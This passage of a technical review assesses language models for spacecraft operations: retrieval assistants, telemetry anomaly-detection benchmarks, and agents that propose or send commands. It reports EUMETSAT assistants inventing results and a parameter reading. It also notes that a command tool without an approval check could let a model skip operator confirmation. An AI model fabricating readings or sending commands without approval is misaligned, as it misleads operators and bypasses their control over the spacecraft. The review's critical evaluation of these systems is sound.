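The researchers also tested whether a model would follow a document that contradicted its training. They gave it false statements, such as that Paris is the capital of Germany, and asked about them. Sometimes the model followed the document, sometimes it gave the true answer, and occasionally it objected that the statement was false. Objecting seems sensible for Paris, but a spacecraft may really be unusual. If a satellite's manual gives an odd sign convention for battery current, the operator needs the model to follow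 it.

In January 2024 the researchers tested newer models for the Columbus team. Four participants each set up a similar system on a laptop and loaded 92 user and operations manuals. They asked four questions about the on-board software of the data management system. A member of the flight control team compared the statements in each answer with a human expert's answer and marked them correct, false or off topic. Accuracy is the share of statements marked correct.

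| Question | Correct | False | Off topic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 25 | 14 | 26% |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 41% |
| 3 | 17 | 13 | 6 | 47% |
| 4 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 40% |

The published totals for question 3 are 21 correct and 16 false, which would give 49%, but the participants' individual counts add up to 17 and 13. With that correction, the systems produced 55 correct statements and 57 false ones. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 53% between laptops, so two operators with the same manuals and the same question could have received quite different answers. The participant with the best score, however, has no result for question 4.

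Schefels and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to using the models without any tuning or careful prompting. Current models would probably do much better. The marking method is still useful because it counts individual statements instead of rating each answer as a whole. But it doesn't distinguish errors where the search missed the right passage from errors where the model misread it, which engineers would fix differently. The questions were also about how the software works, which is easier to look up than the cause of an alarm.

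### Questions that ordinary retrieval handles badly

*Enhancing Operations at Col-CC by Utilizing LLMs, KGs, and RAG* (Bensch, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up for Columbus that puts anomaly reports into a knowledge graph. The paper's example is a request for every anomaly report related to the PDU, a power distribution unit. The software finds the acronym, matches it to an entry in the graph and turns the request into a database query. It then converts the matching records into text for the language model.

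Ordinary retrieval is poorly suited to this request. If it passes the model only the eight closest passages when 23 reports are relevant, the model cannot list the other 15. Even if every citation in the answer is correct, the operator might conclude that the fault is rarer than it is. A database query returns every match if someone has labelled the reports properly.

Bensch and colleagues found that graph search gave precise and complete results for queries involving identifiers, relationships and filters. Ordinary retrieval handled vague wording and free text better, so they recommend combining the two. They report no scores, and their graph search covered only two types of entry, which ruled out more complicated questions.

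### AISHGO's incident assistant

AISHGO, an ESA-funded project on satellite monitoring and ground operations, produced Engi, an assistant for engineers who investigate ground station incidents. Engi uses Llama 3 8B, a language model small enough to run on modest hardware. Policella et al. wanted Engi to resemble a knowledgeable colleague who remembers every past investigation.

When an engineer asks a question, Engi chooses which collection of documents to search and filters it by details such as station or date. It grades the retrieved documents for relevance, and the language model writes an answer from the relevant ones. Another model then checks whether the retrieved text supports the answer. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't catch errors in the documents themselves. If an old incident report blames the wrong component, an answer that repeats the mistake will pass.

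AISHGO also assigns each new incident a likely root cause. One method takes a majority vote among the most similar past incidents, so if three of the five closest were antenna faults, the new one is labelled an antenna fault. The other uses a language model to choose between the candidate causes. Both rely on how engineers classified earlier incidents. Policella and colleagues note that these classifications can change during an investigation without any official record of the reason, so they may contain errors that nobody can trace.

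The assistant also saves engineers' emails, chats and exchanges with Engi for use in later investigations. This keeps knowledge that would otherwise be lost, but it could also preserve a colleague's early guess or one of Engi's mistakes, which a later search might return as though it were a finding.

The engineers who tried the first version insisted on a permanent list of similar incidents so that they could verify their conclusions without searching through hundreds or thousands of reports. Similarity search can produce this list without generating text. The list may be the most useful part of the system and is certainly the easiest to check.

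De Canio and colleagues describe the incident assistant as operational in beta at ESOC and the German Space Operations Center in May 2025. Policella and colleagues report from the same time that they were still working to reduce Engi's hallucinations and that users were still testing its answers. They built a benchmark that runs each standard question several times because the answers vary, but published no results from it.

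### COMET and the explanation of false alarms

Unlike OCAI and Engi, which respond to questions, COMET responds to alarms. Its developers presented it in August 2026. According to *Toward Trainable AI Agents for Satellite Operations*, it is for universities and other small operators that lack the staff to investigate every anomaly. It advises the operator, who makes the decisions.

COMET's detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of telemetry and then rebuilds it. After training on a mission's telemetry, it should rebuild familiar patterns well and unusual ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an anomaly. The detector passes the flagged stretch to a language model, which explains it using the mission's documentation, procedures and earlier records.

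The developers tested COMET on simulated telemetry with artificial anomalies. Their abstract reports that the detector found most of the anomalies, but gives no precision or recall figure. It also reports that the explanations were traceable to documents and telemetry, but gives no score for their accuracy.

The developers tuned the detector to miss few anomalies, which usually means accepting more false alarms. This seems reasonable for a small team that could lose its only satellite to one missed fault, but the language model must also explain the false alarms. One unpruned detector had a precision of 0.148 on real ESA telemetry. At that precision, about 85 of every 100 explanations would be for events that were not anomalies. A large set of manuals will usually contain some passage that seems to fit, and a false alarm with a cited explanation may be harder to dismiss than one without an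 explanation. COMET's developers could test this by giving the model normal telemetry labelled as anomalous and counting how often it reports that nothing seems wrong.

### Finding a procedure and handling a fault

BXS-Lab's *EVA-Bench* offers some evidence on how well a model can do with good retrieval. It has 651 tasks about spacewalks, based on 84 public NASA documents. Of the tasks, 516 are single questions, such as how long astronauts should breathe oxygen before leaving the space station. The other 135 are simulated missions in which the model uses tools, follows procedures and sometimes has to respond to a fault partway through. The researchers tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1.

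They score the single questions with

quality = 0.35 × correctness + 0.25 × completeness + 0.20 × relevance + 0.20 × evidence

where evidence measures whether the answer cites its sources properly. An answer that is on topic and perfectly cited, but wrong and missing every expected fact, would still get 0.40. The benchmark then multiplies the score by a safety factor. A minor violation reduces the score by a tenth, a major one by 70%, and a critical one sets it to zero. Unsupported claims about safety count as violations.

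For the simulated missions, half the score depends on whether the model achieves the mission's objectives. The rest covers following the rules, replanning and passing information to the crew.

UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* reports that nine models were strong at retrieving procedures but significantly worse at planning several steps and handling contingencies. The university's summary does not give the size of the gap. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so the gap may now be smaller.

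The comparison also mixes different kinds of failure, since a model may fail a simulated mission by misdiagnosing the fault, or by diagnosing it correctly and then taking steps in the wrong order. Only misdiagnosis is direct evidence against using a model to explain alarms. The mission results are also less certain because some combinations of scenario and difficulty contain only three tasks. Still, a good score on looking up procedures does not show that a model can handle a fault.

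### A real passage and a wrong explanation

In the battery example, suppose the voltage dips by 0.06 V just after a heater comes on, and the model retrieves a passage from the power manual stating that heaters lower the battery voltage. The passage is real, current and about the right battery. The model's answer is that the heater caused the dip and that no action is necessary.

Part of the drop comes from the battery's internal resistance, and is roughly

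voltage drop = current × resistance

If the heater draws 2 A and a healthy battery has a resistance of 0.015 ohms, the voltage should drop by about 0.03 V. A drop of 0.06 V would imply that the resistance had doubled, which may mean that the battery is deteriorating. In that case, the operator should worry about the battery, even though the heater triggered the dip.

The manual supports the general statement that heaters lower the voltage, but not the claim that this dip was normal. Confirming that the cited document exists, as SpaceHMchat's developers did, would not catch this mistake. The operator or the model would have to compare the dip with readings in the telemetry archive from the last twenty times the heater came on.

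## The language model as a direct reader of telemetry

A more ambitious design omits the detector and puts the telemetry directly into the model's prompt. If an operator asks whether battery 1 has behaved oddly since 06:00, the model answers from the voltage readings in its prompt.

### Why skip the detector

One general language model that could already read the numbers could replace a large collection of detectors, and engineers would not have to train or maintain them. *Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Industrial Signals* (Baranov, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2026) describes this work for industrial equipment with hundreds of sensors. Engineers group the signals by subsystem, train a detector for each group, and decide when to retrain the detectors as the equipment ages. Spacecraft have the same problem. Hundman and colleagues, for example, trained a separate network for every channel.

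A language model might also help early in a mission. *PHOENIX* cites a study of 178 CubeSats (small, cheap satellites) in which failures clustered early and estimated reliability was already down to between 75% and 87% just after deployment. A detector that learns from flight telemetry has almost no data to train on at that point, whereas a language model's training data probably included text about batteries and eclipses.

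A language model can also explain what is odd about a reading. The detector in the battery example outputs only a residual of 0.06 V. A language model's explanation might include that the dip came 20 minutes after the satellite returned to sunlight, when the battery should have been charging.

### Turning telemetry into text

Language models process text as tokens, short pieces such as part of a word or a few digits. Software therefore has to rewrite the telemetry before a model can read it. It cuts each series into windows and usually rescales the readings to whole numbers. For example, if the lowest voltage in a series is 27.00 V, a reading of 28.14 V becomes 1.14 and then 114. This saves tokens, but the model's input omits the real voltage unless the software supplies it separately.

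With several sensors, the software also has to arrange the values. Suppose three sensors read 50, 30 and 100, and then 55, 28 and 104. Baranov and colleagues describe four ways to write this:

| Format | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Values in order | 50, 30, 100, 55, 28, 104 |
| Values padded and joined | 050030100, 055028104 |
| Digits interleaved | 001530000, 001520584 |
| Values labelled by sensor | d0:50, d1:30, d2:100, d0:55, d1:28, d2:104 |

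The labels make it clear which sensor each value came from, but they use up more tokens.

Raw telemetry takes up many tokens. If each of the 33 sensors on SpaceHMchat's laboratory rig gave one reading a second for a 90-minute orbit, they would produce 33 × 5,400 = 178,200 values, or 891,000 tokens at five tokens a value. A spacecraft with 3,000 channels would need 81 million tokens at the same rate. Engineers can thin the data out, but a model given one reading every ten minutes could easily miss a three-minute dip.

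Baranov and colleagues ran into these limits with Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023 that accepts 32,000 tokens. At five tokens per value, that is just over three minutes of data from the 33 sensors. In tests on a wind turbine, their graphics cards had only enough memory for 40 readings per signal at a time. The language model still took hours to process data that other general-purpose forecasting models handled in minutes. To save time, the researchers had it predict only one reading in a hundred, which could delay an alarm by almost 17 hours.

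Newer models accept far more text, but they may read long series less accurately. *TSQueryBench* (2026), which does not use spacecraft data, reports F1 scores for finding several anomalies in one series. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Lengthening the series from 100 to 500 values affected the models differently. Gemma 4 31B's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.63 and DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 0.93 to 0.84, while Claude 3 Haiku's improved.

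### How ATSADBench works

The most direct test on spacecraft telemetry is ATSADBench, which Liu, Luo and colleagues released in January 2026 in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*. It contains 108,000 data points from simulations of a satellite's attitude control system, which keeps it pointing the right way. The 72,000 training points are fault-free, and half of the 36,000 test points are anomalous.

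Each simulation runs normally for 1,500 seconds and then has a faulty sensor for 500 seconds. The sensor is either a gyroscope or a star sensor, which works out the satellite's orientation from the stars. If x(t) is the correct reading at time t and the fault begins at t₁, the three types of anomaly are:

- fixed value: reading = x(t₁), so the sensor freezes
- constant deviation: reading = x(t) + b, where b is a fixed offset
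- time-varying deviation: reading = x(t) + δ(t), where the error δ changes over time

Each type appears in three settings, which makes nine tasks. In the first, the model receives one signal. In the other two it receives several, and the faulty sensor is either a backup or an active one that the control software relies on. A faulty active sensor can cause much more trouble. If it freezes, the software may keep firing the thrusters to correct an error that doesn't exist.

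Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, two open models they could run on their own computers, and left out commercial models for confidentiality. They used each model in two ways. In direct labelling, the model listed the readings that looked anomalous. In prediction, it forecast readings for a detector like Hundman and colleagues', which flags large forecasting errors. With prediction, the operator gets no explanation of what is odd, because the model returns only numbers.

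### What the models scored

The table gives the average F1 for each setting. The last three rows show conventional detectors, which learned from the fault-free training data. The language models had no such training and received no examples in these tests.

| Method | One signal | Several signals, backup sensor faulty | Several signals, active sensor faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, labelling | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
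| Qwen3, labelling | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3, predicting | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3, predicting | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Sub-Adjacent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| TFMAE | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| GCAD | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

When predicting, both language models beat all three detectors on single signals. Qwen3 reached 0.97 on time-varying deviations. GCAD did badly here, but it learns how signals influence one another, so it has little to use in a single signal.

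With several signals, GCAD scored much higher than the language models. Half the test data is anomalous, so a program that flagged every reading would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. Neither language model reached that F1 when given several signals.

Liu and colleagues found that the models flagged normal fluctuations in the healthy signals as anomalies. Window length may also matter. For direct labelling, the models received 250 seconds of a single signal but only five seconds of several signals, and a constant offset can look normal for five seconds. The researchers chose these lengths because they worked best in early trials. GCAD needed only 15 seconds, but it had learned from the training data how the sensors normally relate, whereas the language models had to infer those relationships.

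### Alarms an operator could use

An F1 score for individual readings tells an operator little about the alarms they would receive. Liu and colleagues therefore also scored whole windows, raising an alarm when a model flagged enough readings in one. They used three measures:

- Alarm accuracy is the share of windows the model classified correctly, (true alarms + correct silences) / all windows.
- Alarm latency is the average number of windows from the start of an anomaly to the first alarm.
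- Alarm contiguity is the longest unbroken run of alarms during an anomaly divided by the anomaly's length, averaged over all anomalies.

If an anomaly lasts 20 windows and the longest run of alarms covers 10 of them, contiguity is about 0.5.

For single signals with prediction, alarm accuracy was 0.71 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.70 for Qwen3. In every other case it was between 0.41 and 0.57, about chance level. Contiguity reached 0.68 on single signals but never exceeded 0.09 on several signals, where the alarms switched on and off during a continuous fault.

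The latencies of 1.2 to 2.5 windows on several signals look better but are no evidence of skill, because tossing a coin for each window would raise the first alarm in the second window on average.

Even an accuracy of 0.7 would cause problems in real operations, where anomalies are much rarer. According to *PHOENIX*, they make up at most 1.8% of the data from the ESA mission it uses. If 18 of 1,000 windows were anomalous, a model that classified 70% of both anomalous and normal windows correctly would catch about 13 anomalies and raise about 295 false alarms. Only about 4% of its alarms would be real.

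### Examples, retrieval and a fault in orbit

Liu and colleagues then added examples to the prompt. For direct labelling, they gave one normal stretch and three artificial anomalies with explanations. F1 improved by 11% for DeepSeek-V3 and 28% for Qwen3, and contiguity also rose, but alarm accuracy fell very slightly for both models. Simply raising more alarms would produce the same pattern, so the examples may not have taught the models to recognise faults. For prediction, the examples helped Qwen3 a little and made DeepSeek-V3 worse.

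Retrieval was no better. The software searched the training data for the normal window most similar to the current one and added it to the prompt. Most scores rose or fell by less than 5%, although Qwen3's F1 for direct labelling rose by 16%. The test covered only the retrieval of old telemetry, so it gives little evidence about whether manuals or anomaly reports would help.

The researchers also tried Qwen3 on a real fault from July 2022, in which a failing gyroscope misled a satellite's control system and the satellite suffered structural damage. The telemetry covered 45 channels over 2,000 seconds, and the fault began halfway through. Qwen3 detected the fault promptly, but without examples it also raised false alarms for about 56 seconds beforehand. Adding an example removed these and brought alarm accuracy to 0.95. Retrieval produced a false alarm lasting about 259 seconds. One event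 is not enough to estimate how often a language model would catch real faults.

Baranov and colleagues also used prediction when they tested Mistral-7B on a larger set of real telemetry, the SMAP and Curiosity data from Hundman and colleagues. With one signal as input, its F1 was 0.43 on each dataset. Adding the other signals lowered its F1 to 0.39 on SMAP and 0.40 on Curiosity. The best conventional detector scored 0.76 on SMAP and 0.66 on Curiosity. Mistral-7B is now very old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

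The same tests weaken the argument that only a language model can avoid training for each spacecraft. Chronos-2, a general forecasting model trained on many kinds of time series, also worked without special training, scoring 0.40 on SMAP and 0.50 on Curiosity. It was much faster on the turbine data. *Beyond Earthbound Benchmarks* tested Chronos-2 and three similar models on ESA telemetry, and most of them forecast better than a simple method that repeats past cycles. The study did not test anomaly detection. These models cannot explain an anomaly in words, but neither does a language model when it is used for prediction.

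### PHOENIX and the case for training

One objection to these results is that the language models had not been trained on spacecraft data. SpaceHMchat fine-tuned a model to locate faults, and PHOENIX cites ATSADBench as evidence that only fine-tuning gives reliable performance. ATSADBench did not test any fine-tuned language models, so it does not establish that claim.

PHOENIX, published in August 2026, is a design for a CubeSat that is out of radio contact for about 85 minutes of every 96-minute orbit. A small onboard language model would monitor the sensors during this time and send a short health report at the next contact. The design also covers repairs and commands. It proposes TinyLlama or Phi-1.5, which have just over a billion parameters each and should run on a computer that has already flown in space. The plan is to fine-tune the model on 14 years of telemetry from an ESA mission,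 containing 118 labelled anomalies, and to use another AI model to generate artificial faults because real ones are rare.

The planned test is sensible. The designers would train the model on data from 2000 to 2009, test it on data from 2012 and 2013, and keep two types of anomaly out of the training data to see whether it can recognise unfamiliar faults. Their target is a score of 88.8% on a measure that gives precision more weight than recall. According to *PHOENIX*, a conventional detector that needs only 59 KB of memory already achieved this score in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey, 2026).

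PHOENIX has no detection results because its language model is not yet trained. Its preliminary results come from a simulation and some arithmetic. The simulation tested a memory of past faults that would let the satellite reuse an old repair instead of running the model again. About 62% of the anomalies resembled an earlier one closely enough for the satellite to reuse its repair, but the simulation did not check whether that repair would have worked.

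Raw readings from 58 channels would take 18.6 minutes to send after each orbit, but a radio contact lasts only 5 to 10 minutes. Sending only the 1.8% of readings that belong to anomalies and other rare events would take 20 seconds. The 20-second figure assumes that the model identifies those readings perfectly, which the designers have not yet tested.

They also estimate that reusing repairs would save 439 joules over the 118 anomalies, at 6 joules per run of the model. This leaves out the energy used to monitor the sensors, which the model is supposed to do every few seconds. Even one run every ten seconds would use about 3,500 joules per orbit. TinyLlama accepts only 2,048 tokens, enough for about seven readings from each of the 58 channels at five tokens a value, so other software would probably have to summarise the telemetry first.

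### What fine-tuning achieved on a simulated hinge

*LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on fine-tuning. The study simulated ground tests of a motor-driven hinge of the kind that unfolds solar panels and antennas, and recorded 19 quantities, including temperature and motor current. From each record, a model had to identify the type of fault, its severity, the hinge's remaining life and the right maintenance action. The scores are F1 averaged over the possible answers.

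Nine general language models scored between 0.20 and 0.58 without fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, scored 0.87 after fine-tuning on 8,000 labelled records. XGBoost, a conventional program that combines many decision trees, scored 0.90 after training on the same records. Fine-tuning helped, but on ordinary test data the language model still had no advantage over XGBoost, which needs less compute.

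The results changed when the test data differed from the training data. With noisier sensors, the fine-tuned language model scored 0.75, and two other neural networks did about as well, while XGBoost scored at most 0.68. On a different population of hinges, XGBoost scored 0.79 and the language model 0.71. The study also shows that engineers can train conventional programs, not only language models, on simulated data before launch.

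The fine-tuned model gave only labels. Sun and colleagues trained other versions to quote readings and explain their diagnosis, using explanations written by larger models. The best of these versions scored 0.78, but they trained on fewer labelled records, so the comparison with the label-only model isn't entirely fair. Nearly all the numbers they quoted appeared in the telemetry, but nobody checked whether the reasoning was right. The larger models had received the correct diagnosis before they wrote their explanations, so these versions learned from justifications of a known answer.

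### Tests of newer models

The hinge study is also a partial test of models released after those in ATSADBench. Without training, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.38, the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 0.50 and Qwen3.5-27B 0.58. GLM-5.3 scored 0.67, but on only five records. Scores have improved but are still far below what an operator would need. All the models came from Chinese companies, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in eight of the nine complete tests, which may have lowered the scores.

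*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, covers vibration tests of solar panels before launch. Language models were very good at extracting test conditions from written records. But a language model was no better than straight-line extrapolation at forecasting how strongly the panels would vibrate, while a small neural network built for the task did much better.

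*ARFBench* (2026) tested GPT-5 and other models on plots of software monitoring data. Plotting the data avoids having to write out every value. The models were fairly good at noticing anomalies, but on questions about the details, GPT-5 was 7.3 percentage points less accurate than people without specialist knowledge. The published results probably understate what the strongest models can do today, because GPT-5 is no longer a leading model and ATSADBench's own scores cover only the two open models.

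A strong model can also write a detector instead of reading the telemetry. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, Berghaus (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to improve a short program over about 100 attempts, which took an hour. After each attempt, the software tested the program on artificial anomalies, so the process needed no labelled faults. The final program compares the rhythms in each stretch of telemetry with those in normal data.

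On real data from SMAP and Curiosity, this program had F1 scores of 0.53 and 0.49, the highest of the ten methods compared. Berghaus counted individual readings, so these scores are not comparable with those of Baranov and colleagues. The program needs no graphics card and took an average of about 0.05 seconds per series on the benchmark's multi-channel data. It still has to learn what is normal for each series, but nobody has to design a new detector by hand. Engineers can also read and test the code before they use it.

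## The language model as a proposer or sender of commands

In the designs described so far, the language model only displays an answer, which an operator can ignore if they doubt it. Some engineers want the model to also write a command that deals with the fault, such as one that switches off a heater to save the battery. In most of these designs, an operator has to approve the command before the ground station transmits it, though in a few, software can approve it.

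### Why let a model act

A satellite in low orbit is out of reach most of the time. According to *Satellite Intelligence*, it has a few contact windows a day with any one ground station, each lasting up to about ten minutes. If a battery starts to drain just after a window closes, the operator may not see the problem for hours, and may then need most of the next window to diagnose it. If the command has to wait for the following one, the battery could be flat before the command arrives.

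Martin Halliwell, a former chief technology officer of the satellite operator SES, argued in *How AI is changing spacecraft and satellite operations* (August 2026) that people will have to supervise fleets managed by AI because they cannot command every satellite themselves. He notes that one company can now operate thousands of satellites, and that even a medium-sized constellation can receive dozens of collision warnings a day. Halliwell is a partner in a firm that invests in space companies, so he has a stake in the industry's growth. But *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space*, from the American think tank Brookings, also describes operations as moving faster than people can make decisions.

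Rough arithmetic supports them. If a company has 5,000 satellites and each raises one alarm a month that takes half an hour to investigate, the alarms take about 83 hours of work a day, or ten people working full time. At one alarm per satellite per day, the company would need more than 300 people.

This is a good argument for automation, but not necessarily for language models. Halliwell writes about AI in general, and his examples include a neural network that controlled a satellite's orientation and systems that plan collision avoidance. Conventional FDIR can also isolate a faulty component and switch to safe mode without waiting for anyone on the ground.

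The argument for using a language model is that it could respond to faults that nobody wrote a rule for. Safe mode protects the satellite but usually interrupts its work, and an operator with thousands of satellites can't have many of them waiting for attention. A language model could read the relevant procedure, compare it with the telemetry and pick a less drastic response. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) nevertheless describes its system, SpaceHMchat, as a copilot, and would let a model issue commands directly only if models surpass people and the question of who is responsible for mistakes is resolved.

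### The German Aerospace Center's simulation

*Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations* (Campanelli and Hiebl, 2025) describes a complete sequence from alarm to command. Campanelli and Hiebl, of the German Aerospace Center, built their system around NOS3, a NASA simulator that runs flight software with simulated hardware. Yamcs handles the telemetry and commands, as it might on a real mission, and the language models run on a local computer.

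The system has three agents. The Telemetry Agent fetches readings from Yamcs and compares them with fixed rules. The Reporting Agent uses a language model to summarise the satellite's condition. The Procedure Agent uses a language model in a ReAct loop to answer the operator's questions and propose commands. Its four main tools are for searching the mission documents, reading the latest telemetry, getting confirmation from the operator and sending a command.

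The demonstration goes as follows:

1. Someone at the simulator's terminal reduces one solar panel to 50% efficiency.
2. The panels no longer supply enough power, so the battery discharges. The Telemetry Agent raises an alert when the battery reads 23.5 V, below its limit of 24.0 V.
3. The operator asks the Procedure Agent to diagnose the power system anomaly.
4. The Procedure Agent reads the telemetry. The battery is at 23.5 V and falling, and the solar array is at only 18 V although the satellite is in sunlight.
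5. It searches the documents for a matching procedure. The passages it finds suggest checking the health of individual panels, if that information is available, and considering load shedding, which means switching off equipment to save power.
6. It reports that the satellite is generating too little power, possibly because a panel has degraded or failed, and recommends load shedding.
7. The operator asks for a way to switch off non-essential equipment. The agent searches the documents again and proposes a command that turns off switch 3.
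8. The command and the reason for it appear on the operator's screen, with buttons marked "Confirm" and "Reject". The operator clicks "Confirm".
9. The agent sends the command through Yamcs. Telemetry then shows that switch 3 is off and that the battery voltage is falling more slowly.

This division of work seems sensible. A fixed rule raises the alarm, so the operator would hear about the low battery even if the language model failed. The operator also sees the exact command, including the switch number, not just a description of it.

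The diagnosis is less convincing. Between steps 5 and 6, the agent's reasoning attributes the low power to the "recently simulated panel degradation", but the telemetry could not have shown that the panels had degraded or that the fault was simulated. It contained low voltages, which could also mean that the satellite was pointing the wrong way or that equipment between the panels and the battery had failed.

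Perhaps the model learned about the test in some other way, in which case it already had the answer, or perhaps Campanelli and Hiebl wrote the reasoning themselves to illustrate how the system should behave. The second explanation seems more likely, because their account gives the array voltage as "e.g., 18V" and calls the equipment on switch 3 "Load X", which would be odd in a record of an actual run. Either way, the example is poor evidence that the model can diagnose a fault.

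The agent also went straight to load shedding without checking the individual panels, although the documents suggested doing both. The result of the command doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because switching off equipment slows the drain on a battery whatever caused the shortage.

Another weakness is how the system enforces confirmation. The model's prompt makes confirmation mandatory, and the agent pauses until the operator clicks. But asking for confirmation and sending a command are separate tools, and Campanelli and Hiebl don't mention any check in the sending tool for the operator's approval. If there is none, a model that skipped confirmation could still send a command. A safer sending tool would reject any command that didn't exactly match one the operator had approved.

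Campanelli and Hiebl conclude that the system diagnosed the fault effectively and that locally run models are adequate for the task. They did not measure success rates, diagnostic accuracy, response times or the effectiveness of human involvement, which they leave to future work. Their demonstration therefore shows that engineers can connect the parts, but not how often the system would propose the right command.

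### EUMETSAT's four assistants

Vicente and colleagues at EUMETSAT were more open about failures. They built four assistants, none intended as a finished product, to learn what the technology could do for the people who maintain mission control software. Mofie only answers questions from documents, while Fiona, Alex and Sara operate other software.

Mofie did well on two of its four published examples. In the third, it described a procedure that used the wrong application, but still helped the user find the information. In the fourth, Mofie made up its results. The information was not in the documents and had to be calculated, but Mofie had no tool for doing so. Vicente and colleagues suggest adding tool calls to handle such questions.

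Fiona can start a satellite simulator or look up a parameter in a mission control system. Neither was designed for language models, and the mission control system's interface was so low-level that the engineers had to write simpler functions on top of it. They then gave the model examples of requests and the matching function names. A second model call turns each result into readable text.

In one example Fiona called the right tool, and in another it retrieved a parameter correctly. But in a longer conversation it failed to retrieve a parameter and made up the answer. The engineers attribute this to the length of the conversation, the way they stored its history, and the size of the model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. An invented reading is already a problem in a chat, but if the same model can send commands, it may also send one based on that reading.

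Alex follows flight control procedures, the written steps for carrying out an activity on a spacecraft. Its language model, Llama 3.1, was already trained to call tools, so the engineers did not have to teach it with examples. A conventional program fetches each step of the procedure, and the model chooses the tool to carry it out.

The published demonstration of Alex was heavily simplified. The engineers fixed the procedure in a file so that Alex would call the tools in the right order, and they replaced the real tools with stubs that return prepared results. They argue that the stubs made no difference to the outcome. That may be true of the order of the calls, but a stub that always returns the expected result can't show what Alex would do if a command failed or the simulator returned something strange.

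Sara has the most freedom. It reads an engineer's report of a software problem, works out how to reproduce it, and tries to do so on a simulator or mission control system in a ReAct loop. For a report that packet injection was broken, Sara tried to inject a packet and then read a parameter to check whether it had arrived. For another request, it recognised that it lacked the necessary tools. The engineers gave it a tool that lists the problems it can solve, which helps it recognise such cases.

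Sara's three published examples look reasonable, but three are too few to estimate how often it would go wrong. Reproducing problems on a simulator may still be one of the better uses for an agent that sends commands, since a mistake there wastes some time but does not endanger a satellite. Vicente and colleagues needed to see each agent's intermediate steps to understand its behaviour, because agents do not always respond as expected.

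### Putting the model on board

If the model runs on the spacecraft, it doesn't have to wait for a ground station. *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024), an undergraduate thesis, describes an early experiment in which GPT-4 controlled a probe orbiting Saturn's moon Enceladus in the computer game Kerbal Space Program. Signals from Enceladus take about an hour to reach Earth, so a real probe there would have to handle urgent problems itself.

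Maranto ran GPT-4 five times on each of three missions. It succeeded in four runs of the first mission, which required a temperature reading from below 100 km. It succeeded in two runs of the second, which required two readings from different orbits (40%, though the thesis gives 45%). On the third, it was supposed to recognise that it could not collect a sample from the surface, and it did so in three runs.

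In the failed run of the first mission, GPT-4 lowered one side of its orbit to 95 km but took the reading on the other side, at about 147 km. Its tool returned the correct altitude before the measurement and again with the result, but GPT-4 missed it both times. Current models are much better, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the example shows that a model can receive accurate data and still act against it.

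A language model has since run in orbit. *ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) describes a September 2025 experiment on the International Space Station, which Mousist believes was the first of its kind. The model only advised a conventional learning program, which slowed down or switched off a computer's processor cores to keep the computer below 57 °C while trying to get as much work out of them as possible.

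That program used reinforcement learning, which means that it learned by trial and error. It tried to maximise

reward + α × entropy

where entropy measures how random its choices are. A high α makes the program experiment more, and a low α makes it stick to what has worked. The language model's only job was to choose α. It received a summary of recent temperatures and used tool calls to raise α, lower it or leave it alone.

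The language model was slow. The flight computer had no graphics processor, and the model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, had to share a single processor core with other software. In tests on the ground, replies took from 40 seconds to more than 8 minutes. The station passes from sunlight to shadow and back every 90 minutes, so advice based on the sunlit part of an orbit could arrive after the computer had begun to cool.

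Mousist first had the model review the data every 15 minutes, and the results were worse than without a language model. He then extended the interval to 90 minutes, the length of an orbit. Conditions in one orbit are usually much like those in the next, so the advice was still relevant when it arrived. The table gives averages for 24 hours of operation.

| Set-up | Times over the temperature limit | Processor use |
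|---|---|---|
| No language model | 66 | 40% |
| Advice based on 15 minutes of data | 82 | 23% |
| Advice based on 90 minutes of data | 22 | 48% |

The counts varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 24 without the language model and 33 with the 15-minute period, so the increase from 66 to 82 may be partly chance. The drop to 22 is more convincing because it is larger.

However, this remedy relies on the station's heating and cooling repeating with every orbit, and faults generally don't repeat. If a heater fails, the previous orbit is a poor guide to the next one, and an answer that takes eight minutes may come too late. Mousist concludes that language models are unsuitable for real-time intervention unless they respond much faster than the process they control.

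It is also unclear how much the language model contributed. Its prompt already contained rules for choosing α, such as using a value between 0.05 and 0.2 when the computer had run close to the limit for a long time. A few lines of ordinary code could apply these rules in well under a second. Mousist compared the language model with the learning program's standard way of adjusting α, but not with a simple program that followed the same rules.

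*From Human Intent to In-Orbit Action* (2026) describes a different solution to the delay, for managing satellite communication networks. The language model stays on the ground, where it can take minutes to analyse a problem and replay it in a simulation. The ground system then produces a control program of about 200 KB and sends it up during a contact. The satellite can run this program in less than 15 milliseconds. It can respond quickly only to situations its programs can handle, so it still depends on the ground for a new kind of fault.

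### Propose, check, authorise

None of these experiments settles how to stop a model from sending a harmful command. *Satellite Intelligence* recommends splitting the work into three stages:

- **Propose.** The language model writes a sequence of commands.
- **Check.** Deterministic software, which always gives the same result for the same input, tests whether the commands are valid and physically safe.
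- **Authorise.** Flight software or an operator on the ground gives final approval.

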